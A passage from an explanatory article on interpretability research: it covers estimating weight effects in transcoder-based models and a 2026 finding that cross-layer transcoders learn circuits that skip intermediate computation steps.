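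After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model should predict "E". But the largest direct connection from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Treating the largest weights as the model's rules would therefore be a mistake in this case.

The researchers therefore estimate how much each weight changes the output:

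$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3, its effect is 0.42. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, the effect is only 0.0002. By this measure, the connection to "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the strongest ones from "IN".

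A strong effect can still be harmful, so they also measured how the loss changes when a weight is removed. The weights with the strongest effects were helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the 70% of weights with the weakest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Fifteen percent of 331 million weights is about 50 million, far more than the original model's parameter count, so this is hardly a sparse model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped at least slightly on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference is not enough, and that a readable account of the model would need better units than tokens and transcoder latents.

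### Transcoders that skip a step

Those better units would also have to preserve the order of steps in a computation. Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in large models. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so one latent can represent a feature that several layers build together.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the method on a small network whose steps are known. The network decides whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. With 1 for true and −1 for false, its first layer computes

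$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

and $g$ and $h$ in the same way from $c$ and $d$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting circuit therefore skips $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, which the real network must compute first. An auditor who used such a circuit to check whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer could reach the wrong conclusion.

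The training penalty encourages this shortcut for the same mathematical reason it encourages absorption. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while two latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 2. With a TopK limit, writing to another layer doesn't count toward the limit.

Language models show some sign of the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of a cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of single-layer transcoders was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models and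 single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Another researcher changed the penalty on Qwen 3 to count each layer's writing separately and saw little change in how the active latents were distributed, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.
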